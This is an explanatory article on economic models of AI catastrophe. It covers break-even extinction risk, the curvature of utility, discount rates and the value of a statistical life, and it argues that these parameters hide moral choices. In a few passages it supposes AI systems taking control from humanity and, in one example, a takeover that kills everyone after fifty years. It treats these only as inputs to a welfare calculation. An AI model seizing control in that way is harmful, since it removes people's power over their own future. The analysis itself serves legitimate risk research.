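# Moral choices inside the parameters of economic models of AI catastrophe

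## What goes into an economic model of AI catastrophe, and where do moral choices enter?

Economic models of AI catastrophe compare the possible benefits of advanced AI, chiefly faster economic growth and longer lives, with the risk that it kills everyone or permanently takes control away from people. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asked under what conditions society should continue rapid AI progress or stop it. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) asked how much risk of extinction a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth, and how much the planner would pay to avoid that risk.

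Economic models of AI catastrophe usually produce a single percentage, the largest risk of extinction worth taking. The economist has to supply many inputs. Some describe the world, such as how fast an economy would grow with AI. Others set how much something should count, such as a dollar to a rich person compared with a dollar to a poor one, a life in 2200 compared with a life today, or a world with no people in it. Critics object that economists present these judgments as calibration, the routine step of choosing numbers so that a model fits the data, when they are moral choices.

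### The parts of a model

An economic model of AI catastrophe centres on a planner, an imagined decision-maker who picks the option with the highest expected social welfare. The planner calculates expected welfare by multiplying the welfare of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A social welfare function combines the welfare of different people, times and outcomes into one number.

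Welfare in these models comes from consumption, roughly the goods and services a person uses. Flow utility, u(c), is the welfare a person gets per year from consumption c, on a scale where being dead gives zero. Jones uses a standard form:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c when γ = 1

Here γ is curvature, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. (Growiec and Prettner call it θ, and much of the discounting literature uses η.) When a person's consumption doubles, the welfare from an extra dollar falls to half its previous level if γ = 1 and to a quarter if γ = 2. The constant ū sets how good it is to be alive at all.

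Pure time preference, ρ, is the yearly rate at which welfare counts for less merely because it comes later. At ρ = 1%, a good year of life 70 years from now counts for about half as much as the same year today. Population enters as N, the number of people who each get u(c). If N people consume the same amount every year for ever, social welfare adds up to

U = N·u(c)/ρ

and if the population grows at a rate n, then ρ − n takes the place of ρ. The last part is δ, the probability that adopting AI ends in extinction.

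### The break-even risk

Write U_0 for social welfare if society forgoes AI, and U_AI for social welfare if it adopts AI and survives. Adopting yields U_AI with probability 1 − δ and zero with probability δ, so the planner adopts if

(1 − δ)·U_AI > U_0

Setting the two sides equal and solving for δ gives the break-even risk, the chance of extinction at which the planner is indifferent:

δ* = 1 − U_0/U_AI

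Suppose AI makes the future 25% better, so that U_0 is 100 and U_AI is 125. Then δ* = 1 − 100/125, or 20%. Adopting AI has an expected value of about 106 at a 15% risk, so the planner goes ahead, but about 94 at a 25% risk, so the planner declines. The 25% improvement is a gain in welfare, which can be far smaller than the gain in income behind it.

The same rule works with years of life as the unit. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) estimates that people now alive have an expected 40 or so years of life without superintelligence, and about 1,400 if superintelligence keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. By this standard, any risk of death below about 97% (1 − 40/1,400) is worth taking.

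The formula is this short only because it assigns extinction a value of zero. Jones calls setting death to zero a free normalisation, which is true on one person's scale because only the gap between living and being dead matters. But for the planner, the same zero is also the value of whatever the world contains once people are gone. If that world has value X, the break-even risk becomes (U_AI − U_0)/(U_AI − X). In the example above, X = 50 raises it from 20% to 33%, and X = −25 lowers it to 17%. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses a separate parameter, λ, for a related judgment about the resources that AI systems consume for their own ends. These resources count as pure waste at λ = 0 and as the welfare of humanity's successors at λ = 1.

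### The Ramsey rule and the value of a statistical life

Economists have two standard tools for putting numbers into such a model. The Ramsey rule, which Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, trace to the ideas in Frank Ramsey's 1928 paper on saving, gives the discount rate r, the yearly rate at which future consumption is worth less than present consumption:

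r = ρ + γg

where g is growth in consumption per person. Future consumption loses weight because it comes later (ρ) and because the people who receive it will be richer and need it less (γg). With ρ = 1%, γ = 2 and g = 2%, the discount rate is 5%, and $100 of consumption 50 years from now is worth about $8.70 today. Lower γ to 1 and the rate is 3%, which makes the same $100 worth about $23.

The notation varies by source. Beard and Kaczmarek use δ for pure time preference, while HM Treasury's *Social Discount Rates for Cost Benefit Analysis* uses ρ for a broader rate on utility that includes pure time preference.

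The value of a statistical life, or VSL, is the money people give up for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. In an example from the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million and avoid one death on average, so the VSL is $10 million. The agency adds that this is not the amount anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person.

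Jones uses the VSL to set ū. A VSL of $10 million, spread over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might still live, comes to $250,000 a year. Consumption per person in the United States is around $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. This ratio strongly affects δ*. Suppose utility is logarithmic (γ = 1) and AI brings a one-time, permanent increase in everyone's consumption to 4.5 times its previous level, against a baseline of no growth. Flow utility then rises from 6 to 7.5, the 25% improvement of the earlier example, and δ* is 20%. If people valued a year of life at only three years of consumption, utility would rise from 3 to 4.5 and δ* would be 33%. At twelve years of consumption, δ* would be 11%.

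### The charge, input by input

The charge of hidden moral choices is that the break-even risk depends on inputs for how much something ought to count. Observation alone can't settle these inputs, because someone must still judge what to do with the observation. Yet economists set them as they would a growth rate, from convention or from data about something else. In one of Jones's scenarios, raising one such input, γ, from just above 1 to 2 lowers the break-even risk from 35% to 4.9%, with the assumed growth and death rates unchanged.

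| Technical label | Moral question it answers | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and social welfare function | May gains to some people outweigh losses to others, and does consent matter? | Everyone exposed to the risk, including people who would refuse it |
| Flow utility, u(c) | What makes a year of life good? | People whose lives depend on things that consumption does not measure |
| Curvature, γ | How much is more wealth worth to people who already have a lot, set against their survival? | Rich and poor people, who gain unequally from growth |
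| Pure time preference, ρ | Does welfare matter less because it comes later? | People living decades or centuries from now |
| Population, N and n | Is a future better for having more good lives in it? | People who may never exist |
| Zero for extinction | Is a world without humans worth nothing? | Animals, and any AI systems that can fare well or badly |
| VSL | Whose trade-offs between money and danger should set the price of risk? | People who pay little for safety because they have little |
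| Expected value | Is a chance of losing everyone as bad as the same expected number of separate deaths? | Humanity as a whole |
| Growth with and without AI, g | None directly; a factual question | Everyone |
| Probability of extinction, δ | None directly; a factual question | Everyone |

Some commitments in the table have no number attached, so varying ρ and γ doesn't change them. In *Discounting for climate change*, Greaves lists several in the standard framework. The framework adds up welfare across people, so a unit of welfare counts the same whether it goes to someone well off or badly off. It leaves out other species. It treats everyone alive at a given time as having the same consumption, a simplification that Greaves calls "by any standards far from innocuous". It concerns which outcomes are better and sets aside whether people have rights against being put in danger. Using it to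 compare futures with different numbers of people also assumes the total view, on which a larger sum of welfare is better even when it comes from extra lives. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) also criticizes u(c) itself, on the grounds that an objective made only of consumption, total utility or survival leaves much of a good life unspecified.

### Three different complaints

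A critic who says that a model smuggles in ethics may be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that an input is a moral choice, that the author did not disclose it, or that the author chose wrongly.

An input is a moral choice if evidence alone can't settle it. The case is strong for ρ and for the weight on future people, because a survey can show how many people care less about the year 2200 but not whether they should. Curvature and the VSL are harder to classify, because economists do observe how people trade money against risk. Growiec and Prettner prefer γ above 1 because most estimates of individual risk aversion support it. The moral choice is to let these private trade-offs govern a decision about everyone's survival. Growiec and Prettner concede that individual attitudes to consumption over time may be a poor guide to humanity's attitude to existential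 risk, and call the area "uncharted territory". Modelers must also choose whose attitudes to use. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford economics institute SIEPR, Jones remarks that the entrepreneurs designing AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

Economists have a mixed record of disclosing the moral choices in these models. Jones reports results for several values of γ and says that the answer depends on parameters nobody can precisely quantify. With γ at 1 or below, it is optimal in the model to accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, and Jones openly makes a moral judgment by calling that "unappealing". But the same paper sets time preference net of the birth rate at 1% without arguing for it. Growiec and Prettner call their paper a "normative study" but describe their level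 of risk aversion as "realistic", a word better suited to a measurement. They also explain that their discount rate combines ρ with the weight placed on the number of people. If population grows by 1% a year, a rate of 2% can mean ρ = 2% with no weight on the number of people or ρ = 3% with full weight on it, so two readers with quite different ethics could accept the same column of results.

Better practice takes little effort. A summary of Jones's paper for non-economists, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, warns that "it is optimal to" is shorthand for what is optimal for a planner with a particular discount rate. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, goes further. Gan models a laboratory that divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. The paper reports the risk of catastrophe and the loss to customers side by side, without converting one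 into the other, so readers have to judge the trade-off themselves. Under one policy, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, against 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

Showing that a choice is wrong takes a moral argument, and disclosing the choice does not protect it from one. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he is taking a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist or will exist whatever we choose, and he leaves the impersonal perspective for later work. A critic on the forum LessWrong still objected to a calculation "assuming away almost all moral and practical problems". The reply was that the stance might be one component of a more plausible view, and that it helps to analyse one element of ethics at a time. Conversely, an economist who sets ρ to zero without saying so has hidden a choice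 that many moral philosophers would endorse.

### Inputs that are factual but uncertain

Some parameters are factual rather than moral, even though people disagree about them. Growiec and Prettner assume growth of 1.75% a year without an AI takeover and try rates from 5% to 40% with one. Their list of published estimates of the probability of doom runs from below 0.01%, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to above 95%, for the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. People with identical values could disagree that widely, and better evidence would move them closer. Jones says that the yearly extinction risks of 1% and 2% in the paper's simplest model are "completely made up", but they still stand in for a factual quantity.

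U_0 also depends on a factual assumption about how safe humanity would be without AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that much of the literature treats stagnation as perfectly safe. If dangerous technologies already exist, growth may lower the total risk by bringing protective technology sooner and making societies willing to spend more on safety. Suppose that in the earlier example humanity faced a 10% chance of extinction without AI, and that successful AI would remove this risk. U_0 would fall from 100 to 90, and the break-even risk would rise from 20% to 28%, without any change in moral assumptions.

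A single parameter can also combine facts and values. Beard and Kaczmarek note that the economist Nicholas Stern's rate of pure time preference, 0.1% a year, consists entirely of an assumed background risk of extinction. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) derives a discount rate equal to the individual death rate plus the extinction risk minus the birth rate. Demographers can estimate the birth and death rates, but the birth rate is in the formula only because the social welfare function adds up the welfare of everyone who is ever born, which is a moral choice.

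## How does the curvature of utility decide how much extinction risk is acceptable?

In most models of AI catastrophe, the planner accepts a risk of extinction mainly in return for faster growth, so how much risk is worth taking depends heavily on the curvature of utility, γ. Jones shows this effect first in a model simple enough to solve by hand. The figures here come from the November 2023 working paper version of *The AI Dilemma*, which *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024.

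### When to switch the AI off

In the simple model, society decides for how many years, T, to run an advanced AI. Every year of use raises consumption per person at a rate g and carries an extinction risk δ. (Here δ is a yearly risk. In the break-even formula it stands for a single risk that society takes once.) If today's consumption is 1, consumption after T years is c = e^(gT), and the probability that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). Jones simplifies by having all the growth and all the danger arrive immediately, after which the survivors consume c for ever. Expected welfare is then

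e^(−δT) · N·u(c)/ρ

Suppose the planner considers one more year of AI. The expected loss is δ·u(c) per person, the chance of extinction times the flow utility that would end. The gain is g·c·u′(c), where g·c is the extra consumption and u′(c) is the welfare from one extra unit of it. Loss and gain both apply to N people for ever, so the factor N/ρ cancels, and neither population nor the discount rate affects the decision. The planner stops when the loss equals the gain, which happens when

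v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c)/(c·u′(c))

The left side, v(c), is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. It is about six in the United States today. With g = 10% and δ = 1%, the right side is 10. So the planner runs the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years of consumption.

How rich that is depends on γ. With the standard utility function, v(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1, and v(c) = ū·c^(γ−1) − 1/(γ−1) when γ is higher. Jones picks ū so that v(c) is 6 at today's consumption, so ū is 6, 7 and 6.5 for the values of γ below.

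| γ | v(c) | Consumption when the AI stops | Years of AI | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + log c | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

With γ = 1, log c has to rise from 0 to 4, which means consumption reaches e⁴, or about 55, times its starting level. At 10% growth a year this takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving that long at a 1% yearly risk is e^(−0.4), or 67%. With γ = 2, the equation 7c − 1 = 10 gives c = 11/7, which takes only four and a half years to reach. Extra consumption loses value faster at a higher γ, so another year of growth stops being worth a 1% risk much sooner.

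The planner with log utility accepts a one-in-three chance of ending humanity for a fairly small gain in expected welfare. Flow utility rises from 6 to 10 if humanity survives, but the chance of survival is 67%, so expected welfare is only about 12% higher than without AI.

The result is also sensitive to the yearly risk, δ. At a risk of 2%, g/δ is 5, and a year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never switches the AI on, whether γ is 1, 2 or 3. The planner switches it on only if the yearly risk is below 1.67%. When γ is below 1, v(c) can fall as people get richer. This happens at γ = 0.5, so a planner facing a 1% yearly risk never stops the AI, even though extinction eventually becomes almost certain.

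### A ceiling on utility

When γ is above 1, flow utility has an upper bound. At γ = 2 it is 7 − 1/c, which equals 6 for an average American today and can't exceed 7 at any level of consumption. Infinite wealth would raise flow utility by only a sixth, so in a world with no other growth the planner would accept at most a 14% chance of extinction (1 − 6/7) to get it. Log utility (γ = 1) has no upper bound, so a large enough increase in consumption can justify any risk short of certainty.

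Jones's second model applies this to a one-time risk. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. AI brings either 10% growth or a singularity, which in this model means infinite consumption at once. It may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the largest extinction risks worth taking. The paper does not list γ = 1.5, so that row comes from applying Jones's formula.

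| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Singularity | Singularity, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 34% | 17% | 38% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The row for γ = 2 is easy to reproduce. Jones sets pure time preference net of births at 1%, and deaths add another 1%, so the discount rate on flow utility is 2% a year. A constant flow of 7 would give welfare of 7/0.02 = 350. Flow utility starts below 7 and approaches it as people grow richer. The shortfall reduces welfare by 25 at ordinary growth and by 8.3 at 10% growth, which leaves 325 without AI and 341.7 with it. The break-even risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. A singularity removes the shortfall entirely and brings welfare to 350, but raises the break-even risk to only 7.1%, because ordinary growth would have closed half of the gap.

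The ceiling does not limit the value of longer lives. Halving the death rate lowers the 2% to 1.5%, which makes the same flow of utility worth a third more. That alone would justify a 25% risk even if nobody became richer, whatever the value of γ. Jones explains that mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". With births unchanged, lower mortality also makes the population grow faster, which counts in AI's favour in this calculation. The result assumes no curvature in the value of additional years of life, whereas Bostrom's analysis allows for it. All the cutoffs use Jones's baseline discount rate, and a lower rate would reduce some of them and raise others.

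The figures so far assume that everyone has the average American's consumption. Jones points out that poorer people would be more willing to gamble. At γ = 2, someone with a quarter of the average consumption has a flow utility of 3 and should accept a 57% risk of death in exchange for infinite consumption, compared with 14% for the average person. The effect of γ can even reverse depending on who receives the gains. If AI did nothing except lift people from a quarter of average US consumption to the average, their break-even risk would be 23% at γ = 1 and 50% at γ = 2. High curvature makes the planner cautious in Jones's tables because the extra consumption goes to people who already have a lot.

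### Where Growiec and Prettner put zero

Growiec and Prettner find that acceptable risk falls much more steeply as curvature rises. If the discount rate is 3%, growth with AI is 30% and any extinction happens immediately, their planner tolerates a risk of up to 45% when curvature is 1, 0.28% when it is 1.5 and about 0.001% when it is 2. At a curvature of 0.7, the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction. (One passage in the paper gives 0.0028% for a curvature of 1.5, but the table and closing discussion both give 0.28%.)

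In another scenario, the AI is certain to kill everyone at a later date. The planner would still adopt it if extinction came at least 42 years after the takeover at a curvature of 1, 196 years at 1.5, or 379 years at 2.

A planner who would accept a large risk of extinction to get AI can still be willing to sacrifice a lot to reduce such a risk. With log utility, the planner would accept a 45% risk rather than forgo AI. If AI were coming regardless, the same planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk.

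Jones's cutoff at γ = 2 is 7.1% even for infinite growth, far above Growiec and Prettner's 0.001%. Much of the gap comes from how the two papers measure the value of being alive. Jones uses the value of a statistical life (VSL). Growiec and Prettner set flow utility at zero when consumption is at a minimum subsistence level, below which a person dies. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level, which is roughly the ratio one would get by entering consumption in dollars per year and leaving subsistence at one dollar.

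With log utility, this choice does little harm, because it makes a year of life worth about 11 years of consumption, not far from Jones's six. But at higher curvature, people so far above subsistence already have almost the maximum possible utility, so further growth is worth almost nothing to them.

| Curvature | Tolerable risk in Growiec and Prettner | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Tolerable risk if a year of life is worth six |
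|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 7.8% |

The last column keeps their growth and discount rates and changes only the zero point. Curvature still matters a great deal, but most of the drop to a thousandth of a percent comes from setting the zero point at their subsistence level. Even raising it from one dollar to $1,000 a year would increase the tolerable risk at a curvature of 2 to about 1.2%. Growiec and Prettner conclude that with realistic risk aversion AI must be almost completely safe. Defending that conclusion requires justifying the zero point as well as the curvature.

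### One parameter, several attitudes

Economists use γ to represent several attitudes that a person could hold separately.

The curvature parameter γ measures aversion to risk. Someone who faces equal chances of living on $20,000 or $80,000 a year would accept as little as a guaranteed $40,000 instead if γ = 1, or $32,000 if γ = 2.

The curvature parameter γ also measures aversion to inequality. If one person is ten times richer than another, an extra dollar for the richer person counts 1/10 as much as one for the poorer person when γ = 1, and 1/100 as much when γ = 2. The same weights apply between generations. When γ = 2, growth of 10% a year adds 20 percentage points to the discount rate through the γg term in the Ramsey rule.

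Finally, γ describes how strongly people prefer to keep their consumption steady from year to year. When the interest rate rises by one percentage point, a household in the standard model raises the growth rate of its consumption by 1/γ percentage points, so a higher γ means a smaller response.

A reader who cares a lot about poverty today might choose γ = 3. In Jones's model, that choice also means rejecting 10% growth at any extinction risk above 1.9% and giving little weight to the consumption of richer descendants. Venmans and Groom (2021) argue similarly about climate policy in *Social Discounting, Inequality Aversion, and the Environment*, where they say that people who strongly dislike income inequality today may well object to the high discount rate their γ implies.

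Several studies have tested whether people's attitudes line up this way. Atkinson, Dietz and colleagues (2009), in *Siblings, not triplets*, surveyed over 3,000 people about risk, inequality between places and inequality over time. The three attitudes were only weakly correlated, and their median values differed widely, at 3 to 5 for risk, 2 to 3 for inequality between places and 8.8 for inequality over time. The questions were hypothetical and the respondents were a convenience sample, so the exact values are not very reliable. Venmans and Groom ran experiments with 363 people on the distribution of environmental quality, such as clean air and forests. Average aversion to inequality was 2.9 between people living now, but over time it was 2.0 if the environment was getting worse and 1.4 if it was improving. They conclude that a single Ramsey rule does not describe these choices.

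Behaviour outside surveys gives a different picture. Groom and Maddison (2018), in *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK*, compared several methods:

| Evidence | Attitude it reflects | Estimate of γ |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax rates | Inequality between people | 1.5 |
| Household saving | Shifting consumption over time | 1.6 |
| Demand for insurance | Risk | 2.2 |
| Surveys of life satisfaction | How fast extra income loses value | 1.3 |

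Spending on food gave a further estimate of 3.6, but it was very imprecise. Pooling all the estimates gives 1.5 or 1.6, depending on the statistical method, and rules out 1. Groom and Maddison could not reject the hypothesis that all the methods measure one common value. They suggest that the survey by Atkinson and colleagues found larger differences because its scenarios were hypothetical.

This is decent evidence that γ is above 1 in the UK, but weaker evidence that the attitudes are the same. The test came close to rejecting a common value (p = 0.076), and the insurance estimate, the only one based on behaviour towards risk, exceeds the tax estimate by more than twice the standard error of the difference. Both findings could also be true, since a population might have an average γ of about 1.5 in every role even if the individuals who worry most about risk are not the ones who worry most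 about inequality.

The tax estimate also depends on a moral premise. This estimate gets about 85% of the weight in one of the two pooled figures because its standard error is small. Groom and Maddison assume that the tax system takes the same amount of utility from everyone, a principle of fairness they trace to John Stuart Mill. Under that assumption, γ equals log(1 − marginal tax rate)/log(1 − average tax rate), so tax rates of 30% on the last pound and 20% overall imply a γ of 1.6. Groom and Maddison acknowledge that nobody can test the assumption without first assuming a particular utility function. If Parliament had a different idea of fairness, or was worried about incentives to work, the same tax rates would imply a different γ.

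Jones's break-even risk for fast growth is 10% at γ = 1.5, twice the figure at γ = 2. The wider of Groom and Maddison's two confidence intervals, 1.36 to 1.83, corresponds to break-even risks from about 13% down to 6%.

### Giving each attitude its own parameter

Economists can separate attitudes to risk from attitudes to time by using recursive preferences, often called Epstein–Zin preferences. The planner first converts the uncertain future into a certainty equivalent, the guaranteed future that would be just as good, using only a parameter for risk aversion. The planner then weighs this against present consumption, using another parameter for the willingness to shift consumption over time. Growiec and Prettner use one parameter for both attitudes, and say that recursive preferences would allow a more general and rigorous analysis.

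With this separation, the economist still has to make moral choices. In the usual form of these preferences, if risk aversion is above 1 and extinction has a value of zero, any chance of extinction reduces the certainty equivalent to zero. The economist therefore has to give extinction a small positive value, and the result depends heavily on which one. Suppose risk aversion is 2, survival is worth 100 and the risk is 10%. The certainty equivalent is 53 if extinction is valued at 10, and 9 if it is valued at 1.

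A planner who simply adds up welfare has no aversion to inequality in well-being, but a model can include this aversion as a separate parameter. Layard and Oparina (2026), in *What is the public's social welfare function?*, asked a representative sample of 2,068 people in the UK how they would distribute life satisfaction. The median answer corresponds to adding up roughly the square roots of people's well-being, so that gains to the worse off count for more. If this also applies to extinction, taking square roots lowers the break-even risk from 20% to about 11% when AI raises everyone's flow utility from 6 to 7.5, with γ unchanged. Estimates of γ may already reflect some of this concern, since Venmans and Groom note that experiments on inequality can pick up both aversion to inequality in well-being and the curvature of utility without separating them.

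### Choosing γ by its results

Jones calls the singularity result at γ = 1 and below "unappealing" and treats that judgment as a reason to favour values of γ above 1. This would be a mistake if γ only measured how people behave, since a disturbing result is no evidence about how much insurance people buy, but it is defensible if γ is at least partly a moral weight. Philosophers call this method reflective equilibrium, in which people test a principle against what it implies and revise whichever they trust less. Venmans and Groom describe their experiments as a step in that process.

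Jones's other defence is that a large economics literature uses γ above 1 for reasons unconnected with AI, so the planner's caution at γ = 2 follows from a standard assumption rather than a wish to reach a cautious answer. Groom and Maddison list earlier proposals of about 2 from Nicholas Stern in 1977, 2 from Partha Dasgupta and between 2 and 4 from Christian Gollier, and the French government's advisers used 2 in 2005. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (2024), a LessWrong post by the blogger harsimony, adds an argument from finance. Investors who maximise log utility hold very risky portfolios, possibly because the strategy is so sensitive to errors in the estimated probabilities, and estimates of AI risk are far less reliable than those for stocks.

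The defence works better for "above 1" than for "2 or more". Dasgupta's figure came from introspection about inequality, so it is also a moral judgment, though about a different subject. Groom and Maddison cite a survey of over 200 experts on discounting that found a mean of 1.3 and a median of 1. The UK Treasury's guidance on public spending still uses 1, according to CETEx's *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book* (2026). A value barely above 1 puts a ceiling on utility, but at γ = 1.01 the planner still accepts a 93% risk of extinction for a singularity.

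A harder problem is that all these estimates come from ordinary incomes. Economists can use taxes, savings and insurance to estimate how people value moderate changes in what they have, but not whether utility has a ceiling at 55 times today's consumption (about $2.2 million a year per person), let alone at infinity. People might have a γ of 1.5 over the range economists can observe and a lower one beyond it, for instance if AI created new goods that they valued highly. The singularity results depend almost entirely on the part of the curve where there is no data, so there is little evidence to weigh against a judgment like Jones's.

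The same test can count against high values of γ. At γ = 2, flow utility is 7 − 1/c, which reaches zero at a seventh of average US consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Many people live on less than that, and the formula implies that they would be better off dead. At γ = 3 the threshold is about $11,000, whereas with log utility it is about $100. The problem doesn't arise in Jones's model, because everyone in it has the same consumption. But the implication is surely at least as unappealing as the singularity result. An economist could avoid both by using a function that is flatter for the very rich and assigns higher utility to the poor, but would then have to justify each end of it separately.

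## When does the discount rate decide the answer, and when does it cancel out?

The economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus disagreed about climate policy largely because they chose different discount rates, and the same could be true of disputes about AI. In *Robust Longterm Comparisons* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord writes that a big disagreement about trading economic benefits against existential risk almost always comes down to pure time preference, ρ. Almost all philosophers set ρ at zero, while economists more often use about 1% a year. The difference hardly matters over a generation. But at 1%, damage that starts in 500 years and lasts a billion years counts for less than one year of the same damage today.

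Ord was therefore surprised to find that ρ has no effect on the decision in Jones's simple model.

### Why the rate can cancel

In that model, social welfare is a constant flow utility multiplied by N/ρ, with or without AI. In the earlier example, AI raises flow utility from 6 to 7.5. The planner therefore compares 600 per person with 750 at ρ = 1%, and 6,000 with 7,500 at ρ = 0.1%. Both values are ten times larger at the lower rate, so their ratio is still 1.25 and the break-even risk is still 20%.

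Ord shows that the result needs neither a constant flow nor a constant rate. Let d(t) be the weight on welfare at time t, n(t) the population and u(t) flow utility. The value of the future is

V = ∫ d(t)·n(t)·u(t) dt

Suppose AI multiplies u(t) by the same number k at every date and changes nothing else. The k comes outside the integral, so the future is now worth kV. If humanity survives the introduction of AI with probability s, and extinction is worth zero, adopting AI has an expected value of s·k·V. The planner adopts if this exceeds V, which means

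s > 1/k

The break-even risk is 1 − 1/k, which does not depend on V, d(t) or n(t). The result therefore holds for any discount function that keeps V finite, whether the population grows or shrinks, and whether the planner uses total or average welfare at each date. Other extinction risks also cancel out if AI leaves them unchanged, because the chance of surviving to each date is one more factor inside the integral.

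If AI made life ten times better, the formula would justify a 90% risk of extinction. Ord finds this disconcerting but partly a matter of definition, since calling a life twice as good arguably means that you would risk a 50% chance of death to get it. A tenfold gain in welfare is also far out of reach in Jones's calibration. With log utility, it would take more than 10²³ times today's consumption, and with γ = 2, the welfare multiple k can't exceed 7/6. People who no longer disagree about ρ can still disagree about k, because it depends on the curvature of utility and the value of a year of life.

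### Where the result breaks down

The discount rate cancels out only if AI improves welfare by the same proportion at every date. In Jones's richer model it doesn't, because consumption grows by 2% a year even without AI. At γ = 2, a singularity multiplies flow utility by 1.17 today, but by only 1.06 in 50 years and 1.02 in 100 years, since ordinary growth would have brought people close to the ceiling on utility by then. A patient planner gives more weight to the later dates, when AI adds little, and so accepts less risk.

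With log utility and 10% growth, patience raises the break-even risk instead of lowering it, because log utility has no ceiling and the gap between the two futures keeps widening. Lowering the effective discount rate on flow utility from 2% to 0.55% raises the break-even risk from 36% to 60%. At γ = 2, the same change lowers it from 4.9% to 2.4%. Caring about the distant future can therefore justify either more or less caution about AI, even when longer lives play no part.

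Ord's comparison is also between adopting AI now and never adopting it. But Ord notes that people worried about existential risk typically want AI developed more slowly and carefully, and concedes that the value of a delay does depend on discounting. Suppose successful AI makes life 25% better, and waiting would reduce the extinction risk from 10% to 5%. With a constant population and no other dangers, the longest wait worth accepting is about 8 years at a discount rate of 5%, 20 years at 2%, 41 years at 1% and 405 years at 0.1%. These figures treat people who die during the wait as fully replaced by others. A planner concerned only with people now alive, like Bostrom's, would not accept that assumption.

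*‘The AI Dilemma’*, Tom Houlden's summary and extension of Jones's paper, models a six-month pause. In the model, AI brings 30% growth and an extinction risk of 1% a year, which the pause reduces to 0.95% or 0.9%. Pausing raises welfare only when curvature is fairly low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction in risk. In the best case, it raises the value of the future by 3.27%. In the other cases, delaying faster growth lowers welfare more than the added safety raises it.

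AI may also change the risk of extinction in later years, and a lower discount rate gives that change more weight. Suppose humanity faces a risk of 0.1% a year without AI, and that AI, once society has survived its introduction, removes this risk and makes life 25% better. The break-even risk is then 27% at ρ = 1% and 60% at ρ = 0.1%. Suppose instead that the world is safe without AI, and that AI adds a lasting risk of 0.1% a year. A planner with ρ = 1% would still accept a 12% risk at the start, while one with ρ = 0.1% would refuse AI even if its introduction were perfectly safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically positive, so the first case is a serious possibility.

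Finally, Ord gives the catastrophe a value of zero. A commenter on Ord's forum post objects that most existential risk from AI involves AI systems or an undesirable group of humans taking control, not extinction, and suggests that a constant multiple might preserve the result. A constant multiple does preserve it. If the world after a takeover is worth half as much as today's world at every date, the break-even risk in the 25% example is still 33% under any discount function. The result fails if the harm comes late. Suppose a takeover left people's lives unchanged for 50 years and then killed everyone. At a 2% discount rate, those 50 years account for 63% of the value of the future without AI, so the break-even risk is 40%. At 0.1%, they account for 5%, and the break-even risk is 21%.

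### Longer lives reverse the effect

The largest effect of discounting in Jones's working paper comes from lower mortality. The model discounts flow utility at an effective rate of ρ − b + m, where b is the birth rate and m is the death rate. Jones lowers ρ − b from 1% to −0.45% and recalculates the largest risk worth taking for a singularity. The figures below use γ = 2. The top and bottom rows come from the paper, and the middle rows are calculated with the same formula.

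| ρ − b | Death rate stays at 1% | AI halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 0.5% | 6.1% | 37% |
| 0% | 4.8% | 52% |
| −0.45% | 3.1% | 91.2% |

A negative ρ − b is less extreme than it sounds, because ρ itself can still be positive. If the birth rate equals today's death rate of 1% a year, moving from the top row to the bottom row means lowering ρ from 2% to 0.55%.

Without mortality gains, patience lowers the acceptable risk because ordinary growth would eventually deliver most of what the singularity offers. With mortality gains, adopting AI lowers the effective discount rate. In the top row, the rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, which makes a constant flow of welfare worth a third more. In the bottom row, it falls from 0.55% to 0.05%, which makes the same flow worth 11 times as much. That alone would justify a 91% risk. At −0.5%, the value of the future with AI would be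 infinite, and the planner would accept any risk short of certainty.

The mechanism is population growth. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so halving the death rate permanently adds half a percentage point to annual population growth. In the bottom row, half of the welfare in the AI future lies more than about 1,400 years ahead, when the population would be roughly a thousand times larger than without AI. The 91% risk is acceptable mostly because of these additional people.

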